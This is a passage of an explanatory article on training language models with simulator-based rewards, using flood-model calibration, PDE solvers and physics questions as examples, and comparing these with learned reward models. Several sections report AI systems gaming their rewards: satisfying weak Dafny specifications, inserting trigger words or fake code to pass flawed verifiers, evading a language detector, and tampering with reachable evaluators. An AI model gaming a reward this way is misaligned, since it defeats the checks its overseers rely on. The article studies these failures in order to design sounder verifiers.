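# Reinforcement learning with simulator rewards: what makes a reward checkable and how it can be gamed

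## What a simulator-scored reward is and how it differs from a learned one

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the reward has mostly come from either a second neural network trained to predict human judgements or a program that checks the attempt directly, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with a known one. A physical simulator, a program that computes how a river, a fluid or a robot arm behaves, can also check attempts, and in 2026 several research groups trained language models on simulator scores.

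Some vocabulary first. The language model under training is the policy, written π_θ(y | x): the probability that a model with weights θ produces output y for prompt x. One sampled attempt, from the prompt to the final output and including any tool calls on the way, is a rollout. The verifier is the whole procedure that turns a rollout into a score, so a verifier built on a simulator also includes the reference data, the metric and the code that joins them. Training looks for weights that maximise the expected reward, and the standard way to climb towards that maximum rests on an identity:

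$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The right-hand side contains only one derivative, that of the policy's log-probability. The reward enters as a plain number, so the program that computes it, such as a compiler, a calculator or a flood model, doesn't need to be differentiable.

### A flood model as the running example

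In *HydroAgent*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to calibrate CREST, a flood model that forecasters at the U.S. National Weather Service use in real time to issue flash-flood warnings. CREST divides a river basin into grid cells. For each hour, it splits the rain on each cell into runoff, infiltration and evaporation, then routes the water downstream. CREST's parameters, such as how much water the soil holds and how fast a channel carries it, vary from basin to basin. Calibration means adjusting them until the simulated flow at a stream gauge resembles the recorded flow, which takes an expert hours to days per gauge.

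The policy sets 13 multipliers that scale whole parameter maps up or down without changing their spatial pattern. Eleven of them vary and two stay fixed. Each has a range that the authors consider physically reasonable. For example, the multiplier on soil-water capacity can run from 0.1 to 10, while the one on evaporation has to stay between 0.8 and 1.2.

In each rollout here, the policy uses four tools over many turns. `set_parameters` writes the multipliers into a copy of CREST's control file. `run_simulation` runs the model and returns the simulated and observed flow for every hour, with summaries such as the error in the flood peak and its delay. `evaluate` computes the measures of fit against the gauge record, and `parse_failure` turns those measures into a written diagnosis with possible causes. An episode can last up to 50 turns, but it ends sooner if the fit reaches a target, five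 rounds pass without improvement, or the time limit is reached. Training uses ten gauges in the United States, with basins of 539 to 2,401 square kilometres. Four others, with basins of 329 to 40,792 square kilometres, are used only for testing, so the largest test basin is about 17 times the size of the largest training basin.

The main ingredient of the reward is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which compares the observed flow Q^obs with the simulated flow Q^sim at each hour t:

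$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q^{\mathrm{obs}}_t - Q^{\mathrm{sim}}_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q^{\mathrm{obs}}_t - \overline{Q^{\mathrm{obs}}})^2}$$

A perfect match scores 1, a simulation no better than always predicting the mean observed flow scores 0, and there is no lower limit. The full reward adds smaller terms for intermediate steps. An algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turns the rewards into weight updates by comparing rollouts for the same prompt, and no part of the process uses a learned judge.

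### Three uses of a simulator

In HydroAgent the simulator is fixed and trusted, and the policy chooses its inputs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (RLVP), by Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), the policy writes the simulator instead. It receives a prompt describing a partial differential equation, such as one for heat flow or fluid motion, and writes a program meant to solve it numerically. The verifier runs the program on hidden test cases and measures how far its output is from a reference solution. Because the policy wrote the solver being tested, the reward's reliability depends on the reference solutions and the comparison code.

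A simulator can also produce an answer key. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) generated random mechanical scenes of pulleys, blocks and wedges, ran them in the physics engine MuJoCo, and converted the recorded motion into questions, such as the velocity of a given block after three seconds. The policy answers in text and earns a positive reward if its final number is within 5% of the simulated value, and nothing otherwise. They developed this method, Sim2Reason, after finding that models given the simulator as a tool struggled to write simulation code that ran and was physically accurate. Cai and colleagues had a similar problem, since most early programs from an untrained policy fail before they yield any physical feedback, so they first trained the model to imitate a bank of working solvers.

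What can go wrong depends on where the policy's output enters the computation. HydroAgent's policy supplies numbers to CREST and could in principle push it into odd regimes, which is one reason for the parameter ranges. RLVP runs arbitrary code written by the model it is training. Sim2Reason's policy never interacts with the simulator, but a badly made question can still reward bad physics. For example, if a block slides on a movable wedge, a model might treat the two as a single body and still get the right number. To catch such cases, Prabhudesai and colleagues simulated each scene again with a component removed or a joint made rigid, and discarded the question if the answer stayed the same. This removed about 15% of the questions.

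All of these belong to a family called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Li and colleagues credit its formalisation to Tülu 3, a 2024 paper by Nathan Lambert and colleagues on training open language models. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, is also usually cited. According to Cai and colleagues, its rewards came from rules that checked the answer's accuracy and format, and the variant R1-Zero avoided learned reward models. RLVR verifiers mostly return pass or fail, but two flood simulations can both run without error and differ enormously in quality, so HydroAgent and RLVP use graded scores. Sim2Reason still uses pass or fail, with a threshold of 5%.

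### The learned alternative, step by step

A learned reward model starts from people. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a network r̂ that gives each response a score, usually on the assumption that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y'))}}$$

After that the annotators go home. Reinforcement learning runs against r̂ alone, over many thousands of responses that no person has looked at.

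The learned reward r̂ comes from recorded opinions and a network's guess at how they generalise, while an NSE comes from the equations of CREST, rainfall data and a river gauge. Both contain errors. A reward model's errors lie somewhere in millions or billions of weights, and nobody can list in advance the responses that it overrates. Errors in a simulator-based verifier can be traced to specific parts, such as a simplification in the runoff equations, a faulty gauge reading, a metric that puts most of its weight on flood peaks, or a bug in the code that reads the output file.

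A simulator and a frozen reward model both return the same score for the same input, but only the simulator lets an engineer trace a surprising score to its cause. An engineer who distrusts a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.9 can rerun the hydrological model CREST with the same multipliers, plot the simulated and observed streamflow, and work through the NSE calculation by hand.

A simulator-scored reward takes longer to compute than a learned one. A reward model needs expensive labels up front, but it then scores a response in one pass through a network. A single CREST run takes seconds to minutes, a rollout can contain many runs, and HydroAgent needs 32 rollouts for each update. One training step took about half an hour on four H100 graphics processors, even with many simulations running in parallel. Li and colleagues consider this practical because CREST is fast for a simulator of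 its kind, and the method would be impractical with one that took a day per run.

Simulator-scored and learned rewards differ most on outputs far from the data the reward model was trained on. Training pushes a policy towards outputs unlike any it produced at the start, and so unlike any the annotators compared. A reward model has to extrapolate to score them. CREST solves the same equations for any set of multipliers, familiar or unusual. Those equations can describe a real basin poorly at unusual settings, but their quality does not depend on which proposals annotators labelled.

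### How learned rewards fail under pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this extrapolation hurts performance. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then tracked the gold score as they optimised a policy against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

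The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. The authors call this overoptimisation. As their measure of how far optimisation had gone they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score R:

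$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, further training makes the policy worse by the gold standard. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and higher. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed at n = 60,000.

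Their explanation of the decline matters for simulators. They attribute most of it to responses outside the proxy's training data, where the learned relation breaks. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Independent noise added to the gold score could not cause the decline, because under mild conditions the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy score, only more slowly, in proportion to the signal's share of the total variance.

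These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the effect has outlived them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that adjust the policy directly on preference pairs and never train a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how much extra labels help. They derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward for a policy that stays within KL divergence K of its starting point and learns from M comparisons:

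$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can increase the true reward, and the gain is small. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range of their experiment, √log M grows by about 40%. The peak gold score followed this form closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, although a plain log M fitted nearly as well at 0.990. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but left training an actual policy to future work.

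A simulator does not have this limit, because it computes a new score for every rollout instead of interpolating from a fixed set of comparisons. However, the gauge record used to calculate an NSE is also finite, and a policy can fit chance features of that record.

### Learned judges of physical outcomes

The two kinds of reward are easier to compare in robotics than in text, where no simulator can score how helpful an answer is. Robotics researchers often ask a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, whether a robot has done its task, and use the answer as a reward. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, for which guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached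 a mean of 0.77. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole. None exceeded 0.60 on contact-intensive assembly. In ambiguous cases they tended to declare success, which is the worse error for a reward because training then reinforces failures. The 13 did not include the largest models of 2026, so 0.77 may not be the best score possible. Models specially tuned to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

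A reward model can be wrong one time in four and do little harm if its errors are scattered. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show what happens when the errors are clustered. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Every run started from the same policy and used the same optimiser, and only the source of the reward changed. One set of runs used Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images. The other used the simulator's signal that the task was complete.

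| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Training on Robometer made the robot open both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often. Neither the success rate nor the usual measure of Robometer's accuracy would have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer openings. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but when the failure had opened the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to chance. The effect carried over to a physical robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer and to 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

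Luo and colleagues explain the pattern with a known result about optimisation under a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the initial policy π₀. The best policy under such a penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

where β now stands for the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each behaviour by a factor that grows with its score. A behaviour spreads if it outscores the ones it competes with, and it need not outscore success. Most of the early failures barely moved anything and scored low, so opening the wrong drawer looked like progress by comparison. The authors used this rule to predict, before any training, which of three layouts in a block-stacking task Robometer would get wrong. In that layout stacks of the wrong block went from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they did not increase.

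This is the clearest evidence that replacing a learned judge with a simulator removes a real failure. The policy was a robot controller rather than a language model, but the argument about reweighting does not depend on the architecture.

### The gap that a simulator leaves open

Gao and colleagues measured the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from. They noted that their experiment could not detect a further mismatch, between the labels and what people actually want. A simulator-based reward removes the first mismatch because the simulator replaces the learned judge. A version of the second can remain, because somebody still has to decide which computed quantity counts as success, and that choice may not match what people want.

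In the drawer experiment, the completion signal checks only whether the middle drawer is open. Luo and colleagues found that the share of runs in which the robot opened a wrong drawer, including those in which it also opened the right one, rose by 5.0 points under the simulator's reward, with an interval from 0.6 to 9.6. That is far below the 15.7 points under Robometer, but it is probably not zero, and the simulator's reward did not penalize opening the other drawers. Success conditions can also be plainly wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of failed episodes in OpenRUA, a system in which a coding agent controls a robot. About a quarter of those episodes involved a success condition that the instruction never mentioned or a check that contradicted the instruction.

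Even when the reward depends on a mathematical proof, a model can earn it without doing the intended task. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because some specifications were too weak to require the intended program, and the models wrote other programs that provably met them. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, training in which the model could revise its work after feedback raised the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

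For HydroAgent, the score is NSE and the goal is a flood model that forecasters can rely on. Li and colleagues note that hydrologists do not judge a calibration by a single NSE value, and suggest that a vision-language model could one day score the plotted curves. This might bring the score closer to an expert's opinion, but it would also reintroduce a learned judge, with the kind of errors that FailBench and CriticHack measured. Using CREST with a simple formula avoids those errors. CREST computes the flow from a set of multipliers, and the formula measures how closely that flow matches two months of gauge readings. However, a close match can still come from a calibration that no hydrologist would accept.

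## What makes the score checkable

A reward is usually called verifiable when a program computed it, but that label covers three separate claims. The first is correct computation, meaning that the code ran the simulator as intended and calculated the metric without a bug. The second is physical fidelity, meaning that the simulator behaves like the river, fluid or robot it represents. The third is fitness for purpose, meaning that a higher score goes with a result that serves its users better. Rerunning the code can confirm only the first claim.

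Suppose a gauge records flows of 20, 40, 110, 80 and 50 cubic metres per second over five hours, and the calibrated model gives 20, 40, 95, 80 and 50. The mean observed flow is 60, and the squared deviations from it add up to 5,000. The only error, 15 at the peak, squares to 225. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is therefore 1 − 225/5,000 = 0.955, an excellent score that anyone can check by hand. But if the authorities issue a warning when the flow passes 100, the model's peak of 95 would not trigger it, so the NSE is the wrong metric for this purpose even though it was computed correctly.

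Suppose part of the recorded flow came from an upstream dam that opened its gates during the storm, and the model contains no dam. The calibration can still match the record by making the soil hold less water, so that more of the rain runs off. The NSE is still 0.955. In the next storm the dam stays shut, and the model predicts a flood that does not happen. Recalculating the score would not expose this failure of physical fidelity, but testing the model on a second storm might.

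*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, similarly distinguishes a verifier that misapplies its criteria from criteria that are wrong to begin with. It describes a study that trained models on medical questions, using a checklist to score their answers. When a weak judge applied the checklist, the share of newly credited items that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. But the strong judge could not fix flaws in the checklist itself, and judges who did not use the checklist still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

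### Properties a designer can test

Before training, most of what a designer can establish is whether the score is computed correctly. The first requirement is that the same rollout gets the same score every time. Parallel execution, unseeded random numbers and library updates can all prevent that. To test for this, the designer can store a hundred rollouts, score each one several times on different machines, and compare the spread in scores for a single rollout with the spread between rollouts, because training depends on the differences between rollouts. The designer also needs to record the settings of the checking software. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms.

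The policy must also be unable to alter the reference or submit it as its own output. How strict the isolation must be depends on what the policy produces. HydroAgent's `run_simulation` tool shows the policy the observed flow for every hour, which is safe enough because the 13 multipliers it sets are too few to reproduce two months of hourly readings. An RLVP program, however, could simply return the contents of the reference file if it found it. The designer can test the isolation by running a program in the policy's place that searches the disk for the reference, tries to overwrite it and tries to write its own score. All three attempts should fail, because some models learn to tamper with an evaluator they can reach.

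Simulations crash, overrun their time limits and return values that are not finite numbers. The most troublesome of these values is NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Testing whether NaN is larger or smaller than another value always returns false, so code that sets the reward to zero when the error exceeds a limit will miss a NaN error. One NaN reward then makes the group's average NaN, along with the advantage of every rollout in the group. The designer can prepare a broken output of each kind and confirm that each gets the intended score. Hardware faults need different treatment, such as a rerun, because giving a good solver zero when an overloaded server times out only adds noise to the reward.

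A verifier can work on typical proposals and fail on the ones that appear later in training. HydroAgent's 11 adjustable multipliers have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of minimum and maximum values. At a minute per run, one machine could try them all on one basin in about a day and a half, then sample random settings from inside the ranges. For every run, the designer can check that the model conserves water, meaning that rain equals evaporation plus outflow plus the change in storage. Nobody can enumerate all possible programs, and defects can lie in cases that ordinary tests don't cover. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. They also report that a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so a test done once, before training,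 may not stay valid.

Scores also need to vary enough to rank attempts, because a group of rollouts with identical scores contributes nothing to the update. The designer can sample groups from the starting policy and count the ties, then ask an expert to rank a few pairs to see whether the score puts them in the same order. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies, describes a way to turn a strict rule into a graded score. The engineer writes the rule in a formal language, and a program computes the margin by which the robot met or missed it. If a gripper has to close within 0.25 metres of the table, closing at 0.05 metres gives a margin of 0.20, closing at 0.20 gives 0.05, and closing at 0.30 gives −0.05.

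Finally, each call has to run within the available time and compute. One RLVP training run covered 512 problems for 50 passes with 8 programs each time, or 204,800 programs, in one to two days with 16 processor workers. If each worker ran one program at a time, the average program had to finish within roughly 7 to 14 seconds. The designer should time the slow cases as well as the average, since an update may have to wait for its slowest rollout. A call can take far more time and compute when it tests a training environment. Li and colleagues, in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, give the example of Eurekaverse, which uses a language model to write practice environments for robots. Testing an environment involves training a policy in it, and a full run takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors. Tight limits on time and compute can also reduce fidelity. For example, RLVP's fluid-flow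 problems use grids of only 16 × 16 or 24 × 24 points.

### Inside RLVP's verifier

RLVP shows how these properties look in a working system. Cai and colleagues begin with a gate that multiplies three yes-or-no checks:

$$V = v_{\text{exec}} \cdot v_{\text{shape}} \cdot v_{\text{finite}}$$

The factors of the gate V equal 1 if the program runs without error, if the array it returns has the required dimensions, and if every value in that array is finite. If any check fails, V and the whole reward are zero. Programs that pass receive a graded score for accuracy. The gate gives every crash and every NaN a defined result, but it doesn't check the physics, so a program that returned only zeros in an array of the right shape would pass.

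To catch programs like that, the verifier runs each one on hidden instances of the problem. In the simplest case, advection, a fixed profile moves at constant speed around a loop of length 1. At speed 1, the profile is back where it started at times 1 and 2, so a program that just returned the initial profile would be exactly right at those times. The hidden instances use speeds of 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 2, grids of 64 or 128 points, 51 or 101 output times and four families of initial profile, and that program fails on almost all of them. Training and test cases never share a combination of parameters and initial conditions.

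A score on hidden instances is evidence only about the range those instances come from. One of RLVP's eight families of equations, which describes a reaction between two diffusing substances, has just two parameter settings. Each family also has fixed boundary conditions. Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion, is always solved on a loop, so a high score is no evidence that the solver could handle the same equation between two walls.

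The comparison also depends on the reference solutions. Many of the equations have no exact answer to compare with, so Cai and colleagues used three indirect checks on their bank of 71 solvers, which they also used for imitation training.

Self-convergence tests compare a solver's results on successively finer grids. If a method is of order p, halving the grid spacing should divide its error by about 2^p. A solver that does not improve at the expected rate probably has a bug or is unstable. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a solver with a flipped sign in one term can still converge at the expected rate to the solution of a different equation.

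The method of manufactured solutions catches that kind of mistake by working backwards. The engineer picks a formula to be the answer, substitutes it into the equation, and works out what extra forcing would make it exactly true. For Burgers' equation in RLVP's form,

$$u_t + \left(\tfrac{u^2}{2}\right)_x = \tfrac{\nu}{\pi}\, u_{xx},$$

Cai and colleagues chose u = a + b sin φ, with φ = 2π(x − ct). Moving every term to the left and substituting gives the forcing

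$$s = 2\pi b\cos\varphi\,(a - c + b\sin\varphi) + 4\pi\nu b\sin\varphi.$$

The solver then runs with s added to the right-hand side, and the correct output is known at every point. On a grid of 256 points, first-order schemes had errors of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ and second-order schemes about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The orders measured across several grids were 0.99 to 1.00 for the first-order schemes and 1.97 to 1.99 for the second-order schemes. For Darcy flow, the seepage of a fluid through porous ground, halving the grid spacing cut the error by a factor of four each time, as it should for a second-order method.

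These results are strong for the cases they cover, but Cai and colleagues tabulate them for only two of the eight families, and both manufactured solutions are smooth. The Burgers test used a viscosity ν of 0.01, while training goes down to 0.001, where the flow develops steeper fronts. The ground in the Darcy test varied gently, but the training problems include checkerboard patterns.

The remaining check compares solvers with trajectories published by PDEBench, a public benchmark for such equations. Because the trajectories come from an outside source, they can expose errors in the team's own derivations. The check is only partly independent, though, because some solvers in the bank derive from PDEBench's code, and a mistake in that code would appear on both sides of the comparison.

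A result from RLVP's evaluation shows how an error shared by a program and its reference can go undetected. On Darcy flow, the best programs from the trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters differed from the hidden reference by a median of 3.85 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. Yet in the manufactured test, the bank's own method was off by about 3 × 10⁻⁴ on a 32 × 32 grid. The generated programs and the reference probably make the same error because they approximate the equation in the same way. All eight Darcy solvers in the bank use the arithmetic mean of two neighbouring cells' permeabilities as the permeability between them. For ground with sharp boundaries, textbooks often recommend the harmonic mean, which is exact for steady flow straight through a series of layers. Between cells with permeabilities of 1 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.505 and the harmonic mean is about 0.02.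 A program that used the harmonic mean might model the physics more accurately but score worse.

None of the three checks in RLVP involves a real fluid, so they can show at most that the reference solves the stated equation.

### How much error training tolerates

Every real verifier makes some mistakes, so a designer needs to know how many are too many. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using short Python exercises, each with three unit tests that give a clean score for comparison. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 problems while corrupting the test results at a chosen rate, then graded it on 90 other problems with the uncorrupted tests. In the main experiment, each corruption reversed every test result for every rollout in a group, and they redrew the corruptions each time a problem came up.

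| Share of groups corrupted | Loss against clean training (score 0.890) |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | less than 1 percentage point |
| 25% | 1.4 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points |
| 40% and above | substantial |

The title overstates the results. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general threshold.

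The type of corruption helps to explain the small losses. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Reversing all the rewards in a group therefore turns each advantage A into −A, and if this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains and its direction is still correct. Errors drawn separately for each rollout do more harm than errors shared across a group, because they scramble the ranking within the group. At 10% noise, the best scores were 0.891 and 0.893 with group-wide errors and 0.864 and 0.854 with per-rollout errors, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Most of these settings had only two training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

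The same reasoning extends to random errors in general. Let r* be the correct reward, either 0 or 1, and r̃ the reward that the verifier gives. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate ρ₊ and rejects right ones at rate ρ₋, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,r^*.$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant ρ₊ and leaves the correct reward multiplied by J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, J is 0.7, and the policy moves in the right direction on a weaker signal. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and when J is negative it learns the opposite of what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi add that slower learning can also reduce final performance if the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one study they cover, a Qwen model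 reached 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without noise, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

All this assumes that errors strike every kind of output equally often. Suppose instead that the rates depend on some behaviour b, such as using a certain phrase or a certain numerical scheme, and let q(b) be the share of attempts with that behaviour that are correct. The expected reward for b is then

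$$\rho_+(b) + \big(1-\rho_+(b)-\rho_-(b)\big)\,q(b).$$

When the rates are constant and J is positive, the behaviour that is right most often also earns the most reward, so a policy trained to increase reward becomes more accurate. If the verifier always accepts a behaviour b, then ρ₊(b) is 1 and b earns full reward even if it is never right. Averaging over more rollouts cancels random errors but only makes this kind of error easier to find.

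In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is always known, and added different kinds of errors to the verifier. Moderate random noise slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting every answer written in English also only slowed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that got past the language detector.

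Accepting wrong answers with a recognisable feature was worse. When the verifier accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. With the word "python", it fell to 0.6%. The models did not just insert the word. They learned the behaviour that goes with it. For "Certainly" that was a polite opening followed by mostly correct arithmetic, and for "python" it was fake code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues captured this with the average true advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger t,

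$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where S_t is the set of those outputs and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. Common triggers with negative C led to collapse, and common triggers with positive C led to a plateau. Rare triggers with negative C mostly died out before they could do damage.

In an experiment with tolerances, when the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, almost every rollout passed by about step 50 and learning stalled. A second verifier halved the tolerance by accepting errors on one side only. It made fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse models, apparently because it pushed them all towards overestimates or all towards underestimates. A river gauge that overstates high flows would push a calibration policy to one side in the same way.

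Plesner and colleagues redrew their noise for each encounter and did not test persistent errors, so their reassuring figures do not apply to a simulator. If a repeatable simulator scores an input wrongly, it gives the same wrong score every time, so nearly all of its errors are systematic. Even random noise in a gauge reading becomes systematic once it is recorded, because the same faulty number applies to every rollout. An error that adds the same amount to the score of every rollout in a group is harmless, since subtracting the group average removes it, but the policy can learn from an error that changes the order of the rollouts.

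Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, so it is less clear how often policies find such errors in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead examines false acceptances that come with a deployed set of unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report a mild outcome for weak tests of this sort. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other problems barely changed, and the false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. Plesner and colleagues had a worse result when they replaced the unit tests with a language model of 4 billion parameters that predicted whether code would pass. In a single run, the trained model's performance peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the peak was 0.871.

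### When the simulator is a neural network

Some simulators are themselves trained networks. In robotics, a world model predicts the camera images that would follow from a robot's actions. VLA-RFT, a 2025 method, fine-tunes robot policies inside such a model and scores the predicted images against a successful reference trajectory. In engineering, networks called neural operators learn to map the inputs of a differential equation to its solution, and can replace a slow solver. Even if the reward code in these systems is a fixed formula, it is applied to a network's prediction.

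A learned world model, like a learned reward model, has to extrapolate once training moves the policy away from the data the world model learned from. For the reward to be correct, the predicted episode must end in the same success or failure as the real one would have, a property Wan and colleagues call outcome preservation. If the world model shows a cup landing safely when the real robot would drop it, training rewards the policy for dropping the cup.

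Without real trials, checking outcome preservation takes a lot of human labour. In VeoEval, which tests robot policies inside a video model, people watch each generated episode and judge whether the robot succeeded. GigaWorld-1 uses human ratings on a four-level scale that combines task success with realism to tune a vision-language model, which then rates far more episodes than people could watch. Both the rating model and the simulator are learned, and both can fail on unfamiliar behaviour.

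A learned simulator still offers more to check than a reward model, because it outputs a physical state instead of a single number. An engineer can test whether a predicted flow conserves mass or satisfies its governing equation. Those tests catch predictions that break the physics, but not physically plausible predictions that are wrong for the specific case. If a conventional solver exists, the most direct test is to rerun a sample of the highest-scoring rollouts on it and compare the scores. Self-convergence tests are of little use here, since a network's error may not shrink on a finer grid.

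### Availability and credibility

Wan and colleagues compare verifiers by availability and credibility. Availability is how few resources a verdict takes, how early it arrives and how often one can get it. Credibility is how closely a high score reflects success at the task. They group verifiers by the source of the judgement: people, written rules, trained networks, and signals inside the policy itself, such as its confidence. They find that credibility falls as availability rises across these groups. A person can judge any task but takes time, while a policy's confidence takes almost no extra work to obtain but reflects the policy more than the task. They infer this pattern from the literature, and no one has measured both properties on a common scale.

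A written rule such as "the drawer is open" is easy to check only if the program has the drawer's position. A real robot has to infer that position from a camera, but a simulator stores it, so in simulation the rule is easy to check and exact. It is less certain that a success in the simulator would also be a success on the robot, and according to Li and colleagues in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, researchers rarely measure that.

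HydroAgent avoids part of this trade-off because the river measurements already exist. Once the simulation has run, comparing the simulated flow with a gauge record takes almost no extra computation, and the record comes from the real basin. The comparison is credible only for one point on the river and the storms in the record.

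## Choosing the fit metric: what each one rewards and what it misses

Once the simulator and the gauge record are fixed, the designer still has to reduce the simulated and observed flow curves to a single number. Any metric that does this penalizes some errors more than others, and training moves the policy towards the errors it penalizes least.

HydroAgent's metric, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), is the mean squared error (MSE) rescaled by the variance of the observed flow:

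$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{obs}}^2}$$

Because NSE squares the errors, a few hours of high flow can determine the score. Suppose a gauge records ten hourly flows of 10, 10, 10, 10, 50, 130, 50, 10, 10 and 10 cubic metres per second. The mean is 30, and the squared deviations from it add up to 13,600. The peak hour accounts for 10,000 of that.

| Simulation | Sum of squared errors | NSE |
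|---|---|---|
| Correct except for a peak of 104 instead of 130 | 676 | 0.95 |
| Correct except for seven quiet hours at 20 instead of 10 | 700 | 0.95 |
| A constant flow of 30 | 13,600 | 0 |
| The right flood, one hour late | 16,000 | −0.18 |
| A constant flow of 10 | 17,600 | −0.29 |

An error of 20% at the peak lowers the score about as much as doubling the flow in all seven quiet hours. That weighting may suit a flood forecaster, but not a water company planning for a dry summer. Timing errors lower the score far more. A simulation with exactly the right flood, one hour late, scores below a flat line with no flood, although most forecasters would rather have the late flood.

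### Why damped floods score well

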